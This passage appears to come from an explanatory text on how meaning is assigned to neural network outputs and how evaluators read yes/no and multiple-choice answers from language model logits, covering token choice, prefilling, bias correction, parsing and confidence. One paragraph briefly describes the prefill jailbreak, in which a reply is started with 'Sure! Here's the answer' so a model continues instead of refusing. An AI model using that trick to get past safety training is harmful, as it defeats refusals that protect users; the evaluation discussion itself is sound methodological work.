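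Oron Shagrir, who co-wrote that paper, holds a related view that doesn't rely on selection. Shagrir says that a device implements every function its physical states can support but typically computes only one of them, and that the content of its states determines which one. d'Avila Garcez and Odense (2025), in *Neurosymbolic Deep Learning Semantics*, summarise this as requiring the relevant states to carry information about the outside world. In the controller, they carry information about water. Fresco and colleagues object that any such answer presupposes a theory of what representation is, which is itself disputed.

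Fresco and colleagues draw their own evidence for the importance of surroundings from a locust neuron that helps the insect escape approaching objects. The neuron combines two signals, one for how large the object looks and one for how fast that size is growing. The signals add up where they meet. But Fabrizio Gabbiani and colleagues found that an earlier part of the cell compresses its inputs roughly logarithmically, and that a later part approximately reverses the compression. Adding logarithms amounts to multiplying, so the neuron as a whole multiplies. Fresco and colleagues describe the surrounding parts as "tapping off" multiplication from a zone that also adds. They still regard the zone itself as indeterminate, because different surroundings could tap off addition.

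The sum network's surroundings can break its symmetry in a similar way. Flipping x to −x preserves addition but not multiplication. If the same numerals also went to a device known to be a multiplier, the flipped reading would fail because it would turn the device's 2 × 3 = 6 into −2 × −3 = −6, which is false.

Cummins doubts that the way an output is used helps to fix its meaning. If a second device uses the results of a first, the two form a larger computation, which also has several interpretations. Cummins thinks appealing to evolution doesn't help either, because selection responds only to physical structure. A robot that picks up rubbish does equally well whether its states stand for rubbish or for numbers that follow the same pattern.

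Fresco and colleagues take the first part of this argument seriously, but reply that it fails if the surrounding parts do something other than compute, or if the whole system is self-dual. Otherwise, the result may be only relative, meaning that the device computes one function given that its surroundings compute another.

In the tank, the pump moves water, so the chain of interpretations ends. Cummins's argument still makes it hard to say whether N's state is about litres or pure numbers, since the tank would stay equally full either way. It gives much less support to the flipped reading, which can't explain why the tank stays full. On that reading, the sensor's "3" means that three litres are flowing out when three are actually flowing in, and the pump starts whenever the tank is supposedly filling.

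Basing meaning on history causes a problem of its own. *Swampman, Etiology, and Content* discusses the requirement that a structure must owe its continued presence to a process, such as natural selection, that gives it a function. Swampman is an imaginary exact copy of a person that comes into existence by chance, and on a strict historical view its thoughts are about nothing. Likewise, if a random number generator happened to produce the sum network's weights of 1, 1, −1 and −1, the network would answer every question correctly, but on that view its outputs would mean nothing. A defender can accept this and add that the outputs would acquire a meaning once people installed the network somewhere and kept it because it worked. Godfrey-Smith (1992) argues in *Indication and adaptation* that Dretske's attempt to combine reliable correlation with function fails, though in ways that suggest a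 better theory.

Someone who holds this kind of view and finds a network without its list should look at the machine around it. If N's wire leads to a pump that fills a tank, the pump is better evidence of what N means than a label on the case. If the network is on a memory stick with no machine around it, its training data might provide evidence instead. Without the machine or the training data, the finder may be unable to recover the meaning, even though the network's history still determines it.

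### Meaning relative to an interpretation

Cummins approaches the question through adding machines. Numbers are not physical things, so a machine can't contain them. It can only connect button presses with displays, according to some function g. The machine adds if there is an interpretation I, a mapping from presses and displays to numbers, such that

g(x) = y if and only if the sum of the numbers in I(x) is I(y).

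According to Cummins, no further fact makes the display represent a number. Egan uses a very similar definition in *How to Think about Mental Content* and credits Cummins with the idea.

The words or digits printed on a machine don't determine what its outputs mean. Suppose a factory mislabels the buttons of an adding machine and crosses the wires of its display. A passer-by would still read a displayed "5" as five, but in the machine it might stand for something else, and a user would have to find out what by looking for a mapping under which the machine adds. Cummins also imagines archaeologists who know from documents that an object is an adding machine but can't tell how to enter numbers or read the result. They turn the handle more or less at random until they find an interpretation that makes sense of what the machine does.

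Someone who finds a network without its label list is in a similar situation, except that here two interpretations work perfectly. On Cummins's account, both are correct, and there is nothing more to discover about the network. Asking which interpretation was the real one is asking what some person intended.

One worry is that a system can be given too many interpretations. In *Is the Brain a Digital Computer?*, an address to the American Philosophical Association, Searle argued that physics alone doesn't make anything a symbol, because an observer has to treat it as one. His best-known example is that the wall behind him runs the word processor WordStar, given a suitable way of matching the wall's states to the program's. Papayannopoulos and colleagues report a similar argument by Hilary Putnam. Taken to the extreme, these arguments imply that every physical system computes every function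 that a computer can.

d'Avila Garcez and Odense show how easily this happens with neural networks. Take a network that always settles into a single state, and any set of logical statements. Define a mapping that sends that state to exactly the situations in which the statements are true. The network now "encodes" the statements, and it would encode any others just as well. They conclude that without limits on the mapping, the idea of encoding is meaningless.

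A common reply is to put stricter conditions on the mapping between physical states and what they stand for. David Chalmers requires it to preserve the causal relations between states and to cover what the system would have done in other circumstances. Someone could match a wall's state at noon to "negative" for the inputs 3 and −5, but that wouldn't determine what the wall's output would have been for 4 and 1. Chalmers accepts that some systems still perform more than one computation, and this doesn't worry him.

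Cummins himself requires the machine, not the interpretation, to do the computing. Suppose a user reads an adder as a multiplier but keeps the usual values for the numerals on the buttons. The user would have to read the display "4" as 4 after entering 2 and 2, but as 3 after entering 1 and 3. The user would be ignoring the display and multiplying alone, which Cummins calls cheating. Cummins also rejects an interpretation in which "5" stands for Richard Nixon and every other numeral for its usual number, because the function it simulates is contrived.

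Cummins admits that he has no general definition of a direct interpretation or a contrived function, which is the weakest point of his account. He replies that the ordinary explanation of how adding machines add is correct and depends on such a notion, so one must exist. What counts as the same symbol is also disputed. In an exchange with Cummins, Morris argued that someone must first stipulate which physical events should receive the same interpretation. For the sum network, someone would have to stipulate that all cases in which N is higher count as one signal.

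None of these restrictions excludes the flip. It covers every input, fits the causal structure, gives each numeral the same meaning every time, and requires only a change of sign. Cummins accepts adding machines that work in base 3, and translating from base 3 is harder than changing a sign. So a person can reject Searle's claim about the wall and still have two good readings of the sum network.

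### Recovering a lost label list

In practice, someone who found the network would feed it inputs with known answers to learn what each output unit means. Hornischer and Leitgeb (2025), in *Explaining Neural Networks with Reasons*, turn this into a calculation. They record a unit's activation on a set of labelled examples and weight each example by e raised to the power of that activation. The unit's support for a label is half the logarithm of the factor by which these weights multiply the label's odds.

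We can try this on the sum network with just two examples: 4 and 1, labelled "positive", and 3 and −5, labelled "negative". P outputs 5 for the first and −2 for the second. If the two examples start out equally likely, the odds of "positive" rise from 1 to e⁷, so P supports "positive" with a strength of 3.5. N outputs −5 and 2, so its support for "positive" is −3.5. In an experiment with handwritten digits, Hornischer and Leitgeb used 1,024 labelled images and a network that was more than 99% accurate. Each output unit strongly supported its own digit, and the other units counted strongly against that digit.

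Swapping the labels on the two sums would change the sign of both strengths, so the method takes its polarity from the labelled examples. This hardly matters for digits, because people agree on what a 3 looks like. Researchers who fit probes without labels have no such examples, so they face the same two-way ambiguity.

If a two-output network is always right, one labelled input is enough to show which unit means "positive" and which means "negative". If the network is right 90% of the time, one input will match the labels to the wrong units in 10% of cases. Using the majority result from three inputs reduces this to about 3%, provided the errors are independent. The test shows only which answer goes with which unit, not which question the network is answering, because several questions may fit the same answers.

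The test also assumes that the network is more often right than wrong. If the finder has the careless trainer's network, the test will assign "negative" to P, and the new list will give correct answers. Cummins would call that list correct, and so would someone who looks only at which examples training rewarded. Someone who thinks the maker's decision fixes the meaning would say the finder has given P a new meaning and the original network was wrong about every sum.

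## How is a yes-or-no answer read from a language model?

A language model's vocabulary gives the token for every output unit, so nobody has to work out which unit means "yes". Reading an answer is still difficult because the vocabulary holds tens of thousands of tokens, including several forms of "yes", and the model learned to continue text rather than to answer questions using two chosen units.

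### Picking two tokens out of a vocabulary

A language model writes one token at a time. At each step it takes in all the text so far and computes a logit for every token in the vocabulary. A program then picks a token, adds it to the text and runs the model again. With greedy decoding, the program picks the token with the highest logit.

An evaluator can get a yes-or-no answer by letting the model write a reply and reading it, but it is quicker to run the model once and compare only the logits of "Yes" and "No" at the point where the reply would start. Suppose the logits are 14 for "Yes", 12 for "No" and 15 for "The". Greedy decoding would start the reply with "The", but the evaluator compares 14 with 12 and records "yes". The probability of "Yes" as a share of the two is 0.88. The other tokens don't affect this share, so it is the same as in a two-output network with a logit difference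 of 2. Evaluators use the same method for multiple-choice tests, comparing the logits of the letters A to D.

This recreates the two-output classifier, but with some assumptions that a purpose-built classifier doesn't need:

- The chosen tokens are the ones the model would use for "yes" and "no" at that point.
- The first token of the reply carries the answer, instead of opening a preamble or a refusal.
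- The two tokens start level, so neither is ahead before the question supplies any evidence.

The comparison can work well when the evaluator addresses these issues. In *The Computational Basis of Confidence in Large Language Models*, Kumaran, Patraucean and colleagues (2026) showed pairs of noise patches to Qwen 2.5 7B, an open-weight model that accepts images, and asked which patch had the higher contrast. The model answered with one letter for left and another for right, and the experimenters swapped the letters on half the trials so that a preference for one letter would cancel out. The logit for "right" minus the logit for "left" rose steadily as the right patch gained contrast, and changed sign near the point where the model's choices switched.

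### Tokens that the model never writes

An audit from October 2026 shows the effect of choosing the wrong tokens. It concerns POPE, a benchmark that tests whether models report objects that are not in a picture. Each question asks whether an image contains a named object, and the right answer is "yes" for half of them. POPE has three splits of 3,000 questions, which differ in their absent objects. The random split uses any object, the popular split uses common ones, and the adversarial split uses objects that often appear alongside those in the picture, such as skis in a snowboarding scene.

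Jayakumar and Thilak (2026), in *Token-Set Choice Confounds POPE*, wanted to reproduce a published method for reducing such errors in LLaVA-1.5-7B, a model that answers questions about images. Their unmodified copy of the model scored higher than the baselines they planned to compare it with. They then examined a rule that compares the logits of only two tokens, "yes" and "no", both lowercase and without a leading space.

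LLaVA's vocabulary has four tokens for "yes" and four for "no", since each word can be capitalised or lower case, with or without a leading space. The prompt ends with a label and a colon to open the model's turn, so the answer comes in the middle of a line, where the tokenizer (the program that splits text into tokens) attaches the space to the word. Over all 9,000 questions, the model began its reply with the capitalised, space-prefixed "Yes" 3,893 times and the capitalised, space-prefixed "No" 5,107 times, so it never produced either of the tokens that the two-token rule compares. The rule still produced an answer to every question, since any two logits can be compared.

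Jayakumar and Thilak's alternative takes the highest logit among the four forms of "yes" and the highest among the four forms of "no", and compares those. Except in ties, this picks the answer that greedy decoding would write. The two rules gave these results on the adversarial split:

| | Eight-token rule | Two-token rule |
|---|---|---|
| Object present, read as "yes" | 1,174 | 1,438 |
| Object present, read as "no" | 326 | 62 |
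| Object absent, read as "yes" | 182 | 842 |
| Object absent, read as "no" | 1,318 | 658 |
| Precision | 0.866 | 0.631 |
| Recall | 0.783 | 0.959 |
| F1 | 0.822 | 0.761 |

Precision is the share of "yes" answers that are correct, and recall is the share of present objects that get a "yes". F1 combines them: it is twice the number of correct "yes" answers, divided by the sum of that doubled number, the wrong "yes" answers and the missed objects.

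The model answered "No" 1,644 times on this split, and the two-token rule read 924 of those answers as "yes". This made 660 correct answers wrong, because the object was absent, and accidentally made the other 264 correct, because the object was present. F1 understates the damage because it ignores correct "no" answers. The share of all questions answered correctly fell from 83% to 70%, more than twice the drop in F1.

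The two unused logits were still related to the model's answer. Whenever the model wrote "Yes", the two-token rule also gave "yes". When the model wrote "No", the rule changed the answer in 81% of cases where the object was present but in only 50% of cases where it was absent. The difference between the lower-case logits therefore seems to track the difference between the logits the model uses, but with a bias toward "yes". Jayakumar and Thilak could not check this, because their program had recorded only which of the two logits was higher.

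Token numbers differ between vocabularies, so reusing one model's numbers on another can give misleading scores. The eight token numbers from LLaVA-1.5 gave an F1 of 0 on LLaVA-1.6-Mistral-7B and Qwen2-VL-7B, because no object that was present got a "yes". The two-token pair gave about 0.667, which is the score for answering "yes" to everything when half the objects are present. With token numbers looked up in each model's own vocabulary, F1 was between 0.80 and 0.92 for all five models in the audit.

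It is unclear how much this affects published results. Jayakumar and Thilak ran a quantized copy of LLaVA-1.5, with its weights rounded to 4 bits, and the effect may be larger or smaller at full precision. They found six papers with adversarial results for the same model, whose baselines ranged from 73.5 to 82.1 (F1 times 100). Five of the six reported improvements smaller than the 6.1-point difference between the rules, but none stated which rule it used. Differences in prompts, precision and decoding could also explain the spread in baselines, and a team that searched the written replies for "yes" or "no" would have avoided this problem.

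The leading space matters in multiple-choice tests too. Many prompts end with "Answer:", and evaluators disagree about whether the space that follows belongs to the prompt or to the answer token. *Mind the Gap* (2025) compared the two conventions on 15 models. Accuracy was higher when the letter and its space were read as one token, by as much as 11 percentage points for one large model on one dataset. On MMLU, an exam with questions from 57 fields, switching to this convention moved Qwen 2.5 72B past Llama 3.1 70B Instruct into first place.

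A simple check would catch most of these errors. Jayakumar and Thilak recommend running about 100 questions, recording the first token of each reply, and adding any missing form to the lists. Frontera Del Valle (2026), in *What Looks Like a Capability Limit in Vision-Language Models*, instead measures the candidate tokens' total probability and does not score a model if that total never exceeds 0.5. Frontera Del Valle adopted this rule after a small model, SmolVLM-2B, scored 16–30% on colour questions where guessing gives 16.7%. The candidate tokens had a combined probability of 0.00 because the program was looking for "green", while the model was writing "Green" with a leading space.

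Sometimes the first token can't distinguish one answer from another. Frontera Del Valle found that in SmolVLM and LLaVA-1.5, every numbered option begins with the same token, a bare space, so the evaluator has to read later tokens.

### Replies that open with something else

Even the scores of the right tokens are of little use if the model isn't about to answer. This became a serious problem when developers began training models to hold conversations. In *My Answer is C*, Wang, Ma and colleagues (2024) tested six conversational models, comparing the option letter that scored highest as the first token of the reply with the answer in the full reply. To read the replies at scale, they trained a classifier on hand-labelled examples, and it reached 99% accuracy.

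On opinion-survey questions, the first token and the written answer disagreed in up to 66% of cases for the smallest Llama 2 chat model and in about 13% for the largest. Some replies opened with a word such as "Sure", and others were refusals. On MMLU, the smallest model's accuracy was 41.0% by its written answers but 34.9% by its first tokens. The same model refused every question in MMLU's "moral scenarios" section, but an evaluator comparing the probabilities of the answer letters would still have recorded an answer to each.

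Stricter instructions reduced the mismatch for most of the models but did not remove it. Including an example of the desired format could make the mismatch worse. When the prompt contained a sample question with "Answer: C", the first-token method gave C about 85% of the time for the largest Llama 2 model, while the written answers were spread more evenly.

One remedy is to write the start of the reply for the model. Cappelletti, Poppi and colleagues (2025), in *Improving LLM First-Token Predictions in Multiple-Choice Question Answering via Output Prefilling*, inserted "Given the question and the possible options, my answer is:" at the start of the model's turn and compared the option letters as candidates for the next token. This deals with replies that start with an irrelevant word. It also helps when the first token is a valid letter but not an answer, as in "A possible answer could be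 C".

Llama 3.1 8B would have started its reply with a valid letter on only 9.5% of MMLU questions without prefilling, and on 99.3% with it. Prefilling also raised accuracy by comparing the letters from 63.1% to 68.4%, while adding an instruction to reply only with one of the options raised it to just 63.7%. The original 63.1% is surprisingly high for a model that would rarely have started with a letter. As with the lower-case pair in POPE, the logits of tokens that greedy decoding would not choose can still contain much of the answer.

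Prefilling raised the accuracy of all eight models, by 1.8 to 25.9 percentage points when averaged over 14 benchmarks. But Phi-4, a 14-billion-parameter model, still produced an invalid first token on 59% of MMLU questions.

Prefilling also changes what the evaluator measures. Cappelletti and colleagues took the technique from attacks on safety training, in which someone starts the reply with words like "Sure! Here's the answer" so that the model continues instead of refusing. A prefilled test can likewise produce an answer to a question the model would normally decline. Such an answer helps evaluators find out what the model knows, but it misleads them about what users would see.

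### When one answer has a head start

If "No" tends to have a higher logit than "Yes" regardless of the question, comparing the two will give too many "no" answers. Kumaran and colleagues found a similar bias toward one answer when they showed Qwen 2.5 7B two circles, one above the other, and asked which was larger. When the circles were the same size, the model answered "BELOW" only about 12.5% of the time, according to their fitted curve. The lower circle's radius had to be roughly 6% larger before the two answers became equally likely.

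In *RBCorr*, Bhatt and Ivanova (2026) found a moderate lean toward "No" across 12 open-weight models. Their correction starts from a sample of about 100 questions, half with the answer "yes" and half "no". They reason that an unbiased model would give both answers the same average log-probability on such a sample. They therefore calculate each answer's average and subtract it from that answer's log-probability on every new question. As in the loan example, this moves the dividing line between the two answers, here from a log-probability difference of zero to the average difference in the sample.

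The correction can raise accuracy a great deal. On a set of reading-comprehension questions where each of the two answers was correct half the time, Llama 3.1 8B gave one of them about 91% of the time and was 59.0% accurate. The correction raised its accuracy to 87.9%. The version of the model trained to follow instructions started at 86.6% and gained only 2.1 points. On four-way multiple-choice questions, the correction barely changed either model's accuracy.

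An evaluator has to recalculate the correction for each set-up. Bhatt and Ivanova tried reusing it and counted a transfer as successful if it kept at least 80% of both the gain in accuracy and the reduction in bias. Only 10% of transfers between models succeeded, 10% between prompt formats and 22% between datasets. The correction also doesn't establish what a "Yes" expresses, since a model may still output "Yes" for reasons other than the facts even when both answers are equally likely at the outset.

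Bhatt and Ivanova also add up the probabilities of "Yes" with and without the space, while Jayakumar and Thilak's POPE audit takes the highest. Suppose the two forms of "Yes" have probabilities of 0.30 and 0.15, and the only likely form of "No" has 0.40. Adding gives "yes", with a total of 0.45, but taking the highest gives "no". Taking the highest matches the output of greedy decoding, while the sum better estimates how often the model would output "yes" if a program picked tokens at random according to their probabilities.

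### Reading the written answer instead

Parsing means extracting the answer from the written reply. It doesn't require choosing tokens, it also picks up refusals and preambles, and it is sometimes the only option. Frontera Del Valle used it for Gemini and GPT-4o because their public interfaces gave no usable first-token probabilities. When a reply starts with a listed form of "yes" or "no" and the parser reads only that token, Jayakumar and Thilak prove that parsing and the logit comparison must agree, except in ties. In Frontera Del Valle's experiments, the two methods agreed on 97–100% of trials once both programs worked properly.

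A parser is also a readout rule, and it can be wrong. In the POPE audit, the parser searched the first few tokens of each reply for "yes" or "no". For a model called InstructBLIP, the text the parser received didn't begin with the answer, so the score fell to 0.667, the same as for a model that always answers "yes". Reading the answers from the logits gave scores between 0.82 and 0.88.

Karmakar and Chatterjee (2026), in *What Single-Prompt Accuracy Misses*, found a similar fault in their own reliability audit of small models. On ARC-Challenge, a set of four-option science questions, their program marked a reply correct only if the reply or its last line began with the right letter. When the prompt asked five models to reason step by step, their measured accuracy fell to 10–20%, below the 25% expected from guessing, because the models were placing the letter inside a sentence. A second parser,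 which looked for phrases such as "the correct answer is", scored the same replies at 75.5% on average.

Another of Frontera Del Valle's errors resembles swapping the words in a label list. The parser returned the answer's position in a shuffled list of options, but the answer key used the original order. Four models' scores dropped to chance, which made the models look weak. Frontera Del Valle could not see the mistake in the scores and found it only by reading what the models had written.

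A parser can also match whole answers instead of letters. *ABCD* (Nowak, Cadet and Chin, 2026) proposes marking the options with dashes instead of letters, having the model write out its chosen option in full, and using a second model to find the option closest in meaning. The paper tests this method on questions and answers made of random words, where accuracy should not exceed 25%. With lettered options, some models scored above 95% by copying the pattern of correct answers in the example questions. With the new method, several fell to near 25%, but others stayed at around 50%.

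### Token probabilities as a measure of confidence

Unlike a written "Yes", logits show how close the decision was. In the POPE audit, the average gap between the "yes" and "no" logits was 2.07 for correct "yes" answers and 0.70 for wrong ones. For "no" answers, it was 1.48 when correct and 0.96 when wrong.

To turn logits into a confidence, an evaluator must decide whether to count words other than "Yes" and "No". For example, a model might give "Yes" a probability of 0.06 and "No" 0.02, with the remainder on words that might open a longer reply. The raw confidence in "Yes" is then 0.06, but its share of the probability on the two answers is 0.75. The raw figure is low mostly because the model is unlikely to start with either word.

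Researchers report both figures under the same name. Karmakar and Chatterjee calculated the calibration error from the raw probabilities and from the shares for 125 combinations of model, dataset and prompt, and the two results differed by 0.149 on average. The difference was 0.114 when they used a single definition of the model's answer. For one model on a sentiment task, the error was 0.891 with the raw probabilities and 0.066 with the shares. Karmakar and Chatterjee recommend using the shares to compare studies.

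The models were also asked to state their confidence as a number. On MMLU-Pro, a harder exam with ten options per question, five small models were right 16–29% of the time, but their stated confidence was 60–78 percentage points above their accuracy. Token probabilities had a lower calibration error than stated confidence for every model, although the error still ranged from 0.085 to 0.497. On easier datasets, neither measure was consistently better. Whether a model gives a readable number can also depend on the prompt. On the sentiment task, Mistral 7B gave one in only 0.2% of its replies with one prompt, compared with at least 94% with three other prompts.

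Kumaran and colleagues used the noise patches to test whether the logit difference does more than separate easy questions from hard ones, as a useful confidence signal should. Among pairs with the same difference in contrast, Qwen was more often correct when its logit difference was larger. The AUROC, which is how often a measure ranks a correct answer above a wrong one, was 0.907 for the size of the logit difference and 0.864 for the actual difference in contrast.

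As the contrast difference grew, the logit difference grew for correct answers but shrank for wrong ones. We would expect this if the model chooses based on a single noisy measure of the evidence. When the evidence for "right" is strong, noise can occasionally push the measure over to "left", but only slightly. The same pattern appeared when Qwen chose which of two cities had more people, even though its accuracy was only 61.8%. In questions about blurred pictures of several objects, a larger logit difference still went with more correct answers, but it no longer shrank for errors as the pictures became clearer. Kumaran and colleagues think this may only mean that blur is a poor measure of the evidence the model uses.

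### When the model reasons before answering

If a model reasons before answering, its first token belongs to the reasoning, and the answer may come hundreds of tokens later. Comparing "Yes" and "No" at the first token therefore measures a guess made before the reasoning. Parsing the written answer also requires a token limit high enough for the model to finish reasoning and then answer. In Frontera Del Valle's first test of a frontier model, all ten replies came back empty because the program allowed eight tokens and the model used them all for reasoning.

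The usual solution is to read the answer after the model has finished reasoning. Karmakar and Chatterjee took the ARC-Challenge replies that their first parser had misread, added "Final answer:" at the end, and let the model choose only among A, B, C and D. This is prefilling after the reasoning instead of at the start of the reply. Average accuracy was 80.8%, compared with 79.6% when the same models answered without the step-by-step prompt. The form of the token also matters less after reasoning. In *Mind the Gap*, the space convention changed the MMLU accuracy of Llama 3.1 8B by 2.5 points when the model answered at once, but by only 0.5 points when it reasoned first.

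However, confidence is harder to read when the model reasons before answering. By the end of the reasoning, the text usually points to one answer, so that answer's token gets a high probability whether or not the reasoning was sound. A probability of 0.99 may show only that the answer fits the text before it. *The Cost of Reasoning* (2026), a study of models that take images and text, found that the probability of the final answer rose during the reasoning at almost the same rate for correct and incorrect answers. The probability was also higher when the reasoning mentioned the answer more often.

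Kumaran and colleagues avoided this in Gemini Flash 3, a reasoning model, by cutting off the reasoning at 90% of its length and then asking for the answer. Accuracy did not differ significantly from accuracy after the full reasoning, and the logit difference still varied enough to help separate correct answers from wrong ones.

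## Does a "Yes" show the model's judgment or its preference for a word?

Suppose an evaluator has picked the right tokens and "Yes" has the higher logit. The model may have endorsed what the question proposes, but it may also favour the word "yes" or whichever option the prompt lists first. When a prompt ends "Answer only with yes or no", all three lead to the same token, so a single answer can't show which one produced it.

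Survey researchers have long worried that people agree too readily with whatever a question suggests. Braun's *Acquiescence Bias in Large Language Models* (2025) tested language models for the same bias and found no systematic tendency to agree. In English, replacing the neutral options A and B with "yes" and "no" instead raised the number of answers equivalent to "no" by 31% to 203%, depending on the model.

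### Asking about approval and opposition

Huang (2026), in *Decomposing Yes-No Bias in LLM Moral Judgment*, separates these influences by asking about the same decision in several ways. The test uses 20 moral dilemmas, most of which involve choosing whether to break a moral rule for the greater good. After the story, Huang asks the model in one prompt whether it approves of breaking the rule, and in another whether it opposes this. The prompts differ only in the verb, so a consistent model that answers "yes" to one should answer "no" to the other.

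Let p₊ be the probability that the model favours the act when "yes" is the answer that favours it. This is the rate of "yes" to the "approve" question. Let p₋ be the probability that the model favours the act when "no" is the answer that favours it, which is the rate of "no" to the "oppose" question. Huang then defines

z = p₊ + p₋ − 1

b = p₊ − p₋

The stance, z, runs from −1 (always against the act) to 1 (always for it). A preference for "yes" raises p₊ and lowers p₋. If the two changes are equal in size, they cancel out in z, and the preference appears only in b, the bias.

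Each question also comes in two versions, one that lists "yes" first and one that lists "no" first. Here is an invented example:

| Options as listed | "Yes" to "approve" | "Yes" to "oppose" | p₊ | p₋ | z | b |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Yes or no | 40% | 10% | 0.40 | 0.90 | 0.30 | −0.50 |
| No or yes | 55% | 15% | 0.55 | 0.85 | 0.40 | −0.30 |

The model leans toward the act, because z is positive in both rows. Someone who asked only the first "approve" question would get "no" 60% of the time and wrongly conclude that the model is against it.

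Changing the order of the options reverses the sign of a position preference but doesn't affect a word preference, so we can use the two values of b to separate them. Half the sum of the values is −0.40, which is the word preference, here for "no". Half their difference is −0.10, which is the position preference, here for the option listed last. The two preferences add up to the −0.50 in the first row.

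Huang ran the full set of questions on ten models from the Claude, GPT and Gemini families, in 23 configurations that differ mainly in how much the model may reason before answering. Each of the 1.35 million trials was a separate request that included nothing from the others. The main comparisons use 18 dilemmas, leaving out two about a vet that some models refused to answer. The large number of trials makes the results look more precise than they are, because the uncertainty depends mostly on the small number of dilemmas.

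Claude Sonnet 4.5 with reasoning turned off had the largest bias. When the prompt listed "yes" first, b was −0.91, with −0.70 from the word and −0.21 from the position. By the definitions above, b is also the rate of "yes" to "approve" plus the rate of "yes" to "oppose", minus 1. The two rates therefore added up to 0.09, so the model answered "no" about 95% of the time, whichever verb the question contained. When the prompt listed "no" first, the position effect favored "yes", and the model answered "yes" about a quarter of the time. These figures are less reliable than most in the study, because only 43% of this model's planned sets of four matching questions produced four readable answers.

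### Replacing the words with letters

A model with no view on a dilemma could answer "no" both when asked whether it approves and when asked whether it opposes, and still be consistent. Even if the model does have a view, a bias against "yes" might be a bias against affirming anything, rather than against the word itself.

Huang tests this by replacing the answer words with letters. In one version of the prompt, "A" means yes and "B" means no, and another version reverses them. With the two verbs and the two orders, this gives eight versions of each question, in which each letter and each position is paired with the affirmative answer exactly half the time. If the model still answers affirmatively more often than negatively, the preference must be for affirming, which Huang calls verdict attachment.

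For Sonnet 4.5, verdict attachment was +0.04, too small to distinguish from zero. The model had been avoiding the word "yes", since a model that was neutral or reluctant to affirm should have rejected both questions with letters too. With letters, it instead favoured B by 0.40 regardless of what B meant, although this result rests on just 11 dilemmas.

GPT-5.6-Luna, with its reasoning effort set to none, gave almost the opposite result. Its bias with "yes" listed first was only −0.08, which could be zero, and the word accounted for −0.03 of that. But its verdict attachment was +0.42, so it chose the affirmative letter about 71% of the time. Verdict attachment was similar with numerals (+0.38) and with plus and minus signs (+0.39). An evaluator who compared only the paired yes-or-no questions would rate Luna among the least biased models and Sonnet 4.5 as the most biased.

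Luna's +0.42 is harder to interpret because it comes from a different prompt than the −0.08. In the ordinary format, the word "yes" may cancel a tendency to affirm, or the instruction about letters may create that tendency.

The choice of verbs also matters. Huang replaced the approve-or-oppose pair with two differently worded questions, one about the act and the other about the alternative. Luna's verdict attachment with the letters A and B fell to +0.13, with an interval from −0.03 to +0.28, while its bias on the yes-or-no questions grew from −0.08 to −0.35. The +0.42 therefore describes how Luna handles "approve" and "oppose", not a general tendency to affirm. Sonnet 4.5's bias against "yes" depends less on the wording, since it was −0.96 with the new questions.

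Reasoning before the answer reduced some of these effects. It moved Sonnet 4.5's bias 0.70 closer to zero. Luna's verdict attachment fell from +0.42 to +0.22 at high effort, but its bias on the yes-or-no questions hardly changed. An evaluator who looked only at those questions would have missed the improvement.

### Why easy questions hide a bias

A small b can also result from questions that are too easy. Huang models each answer with the sigmoid from the two-output network:

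p₊ = 1 / (1 + exp(−(θ + m)/s))

p₋ = 1 / (1 + exp(−(θ − m)/s))

Here θ is the model's stance on one dilemma. Huang estimates this stance separately by asking for ratings of how acceptable each course of action is. The offset m is the size of the bias, in the same units as the stance. The scale s determines how sharply the answer switches as the stance changes sign.

When m = −0.2 and s = 0.2, an undecided model (θ = 0) has p₊ = 0.27, p₋ = 0.73 and b = −0.46. A model that clearly favours the act (θ = 0.8) has p₊ = 0.95, p₋ = 0.99 and b = −0.04. The offset is the same in both cases, but it affects the probabilities less when the model's stance is strong.

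The near-zero biases in the study therefore had different causes. GPT-5.4-mini without reasoning was close to undecided on 17 of the 18 dilemmas, where a bias would show most easily, yet its fitted offset for the word was only −0.03. Gemini 3 Flash was close to undecided on just three. According to the fit, its overall bias was small because its firm stances mostly hid two sizeable pulls, one toward "no" and one toward the first option.

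Huang also let 21 of the configurations answer in their own words and had two other models classify the decisions. Both found a clear decision in 97.5% of 23,035 replies, and they never assigned opposite decisions to the same reply. Across dilemmas, the written decisions had a median correlation of 0.87 with both the ratings and z. Sonnet 4.5 had the lowest correlation with z, at 0.70, probably because a model that answers "no" to nearly everything leaves little for z to measure.

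This agreement is good evidence that the models have a stable stance and don't merely react to the form of the question. For most purposes, the easiest way to learn that stance is to read the written decision.

### "Yes" after a negative question

Even if a model has no bias for or against the word "yes", its meaning is unclear after a negative question. Someone who disagrees could answer "Do you not agree?" with "Yes, I don't agree" or "No, I don't agree". According to linguists, "yes" usually confirms the negative statement in some languages, such as Japanese, and affirms the positive one in others, such as English, although speakers of both vary.

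For *Same Judgment, Different Yes*, Huang, Lu and Cai (2026) collected 1.1 million replies from eight models in six languages about up to 105 short moral stories. They asked some models to start their answers with "yes" or "no" and continue as a sentence. They classified each of these replies in two ways, using a fixed rule that counted a first word of "yes" as affirming the term in the question, and using a language model to determine what the whole sentence asserted.

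The two readings conflicted in 3.3% of replies to plain questions and 31.3% of replies to negative ones. The sentences still expressed much the same judgments as replies written without a required first word (the median correlation across stories was 0.94), so the negative wording had changed how the model used "yes" rather than its opinion.

The exact wording made a large difference, even within English. After "Don't you think it was wrong?", 99% of replies used "yes" to mean that it was wrong and "no" to mean that it was right. After questions like "Do you not agree with what he did?", only 22% of replies followed that pattern, with a range of 1% to 50% across models. The rest used "yes" to mean not agreeing or "no" to mean agreeing. The fixed rule would therefore misread most answers to the second kind of question and hardly any to the first. The effect is like swapping the two words in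 a classifier's label list, except that the swap results from the question's grammar and is more frequent in some models than in others.

The sentence reading depends on the model that does it, so Huang and colleagues checked it with three judges run at high reasoning effort. On the negative questions where the readings conflicted, each judge agreed with the sentence reading in 93–96% of cases. On plain questions, they agreed with it only about half the time, which suggests that the 3.3% partly reflects errors by the original judge.

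The same study used plain questions to measure the preference for a word. It took half the difference between the two shares, while Huang's earlier formula uses the whole difference. All 48 combinations of model and language favoured "no", by 0.11 on average, which is −0.22 on Huang's scale. This corresponds to answering "yes" about 39% of the time, compared with 50% for a balanced model.

Huang and colleagues recommend either reading the sentence the model writes or attaching each letter to a complete statement, such as "I oppose what Elsa did", and varying both the wording and the order. Answers given by choosing between complete statements had a median correlation of 0.92 with freely written sentences. They were also distinctive to each model across languages. After removing what the models had in common, a model's answers in one language most closely matched its own answers in another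 language for 39 of the 48 combinations of model and language, compared with about 5 expected by chance.

### A probe that loses track under negation

All of this evidence comes from comparing answers with other answers. With an open-weight model, researchers can also examine the hidden state that produces the answer. Jang, Lee and colleagues (2026) do this in *Isolating a Language Model's Judgment with a Label-Free Subspace*, where they look for a judgment that stays the same when the word the model must answer with changes.

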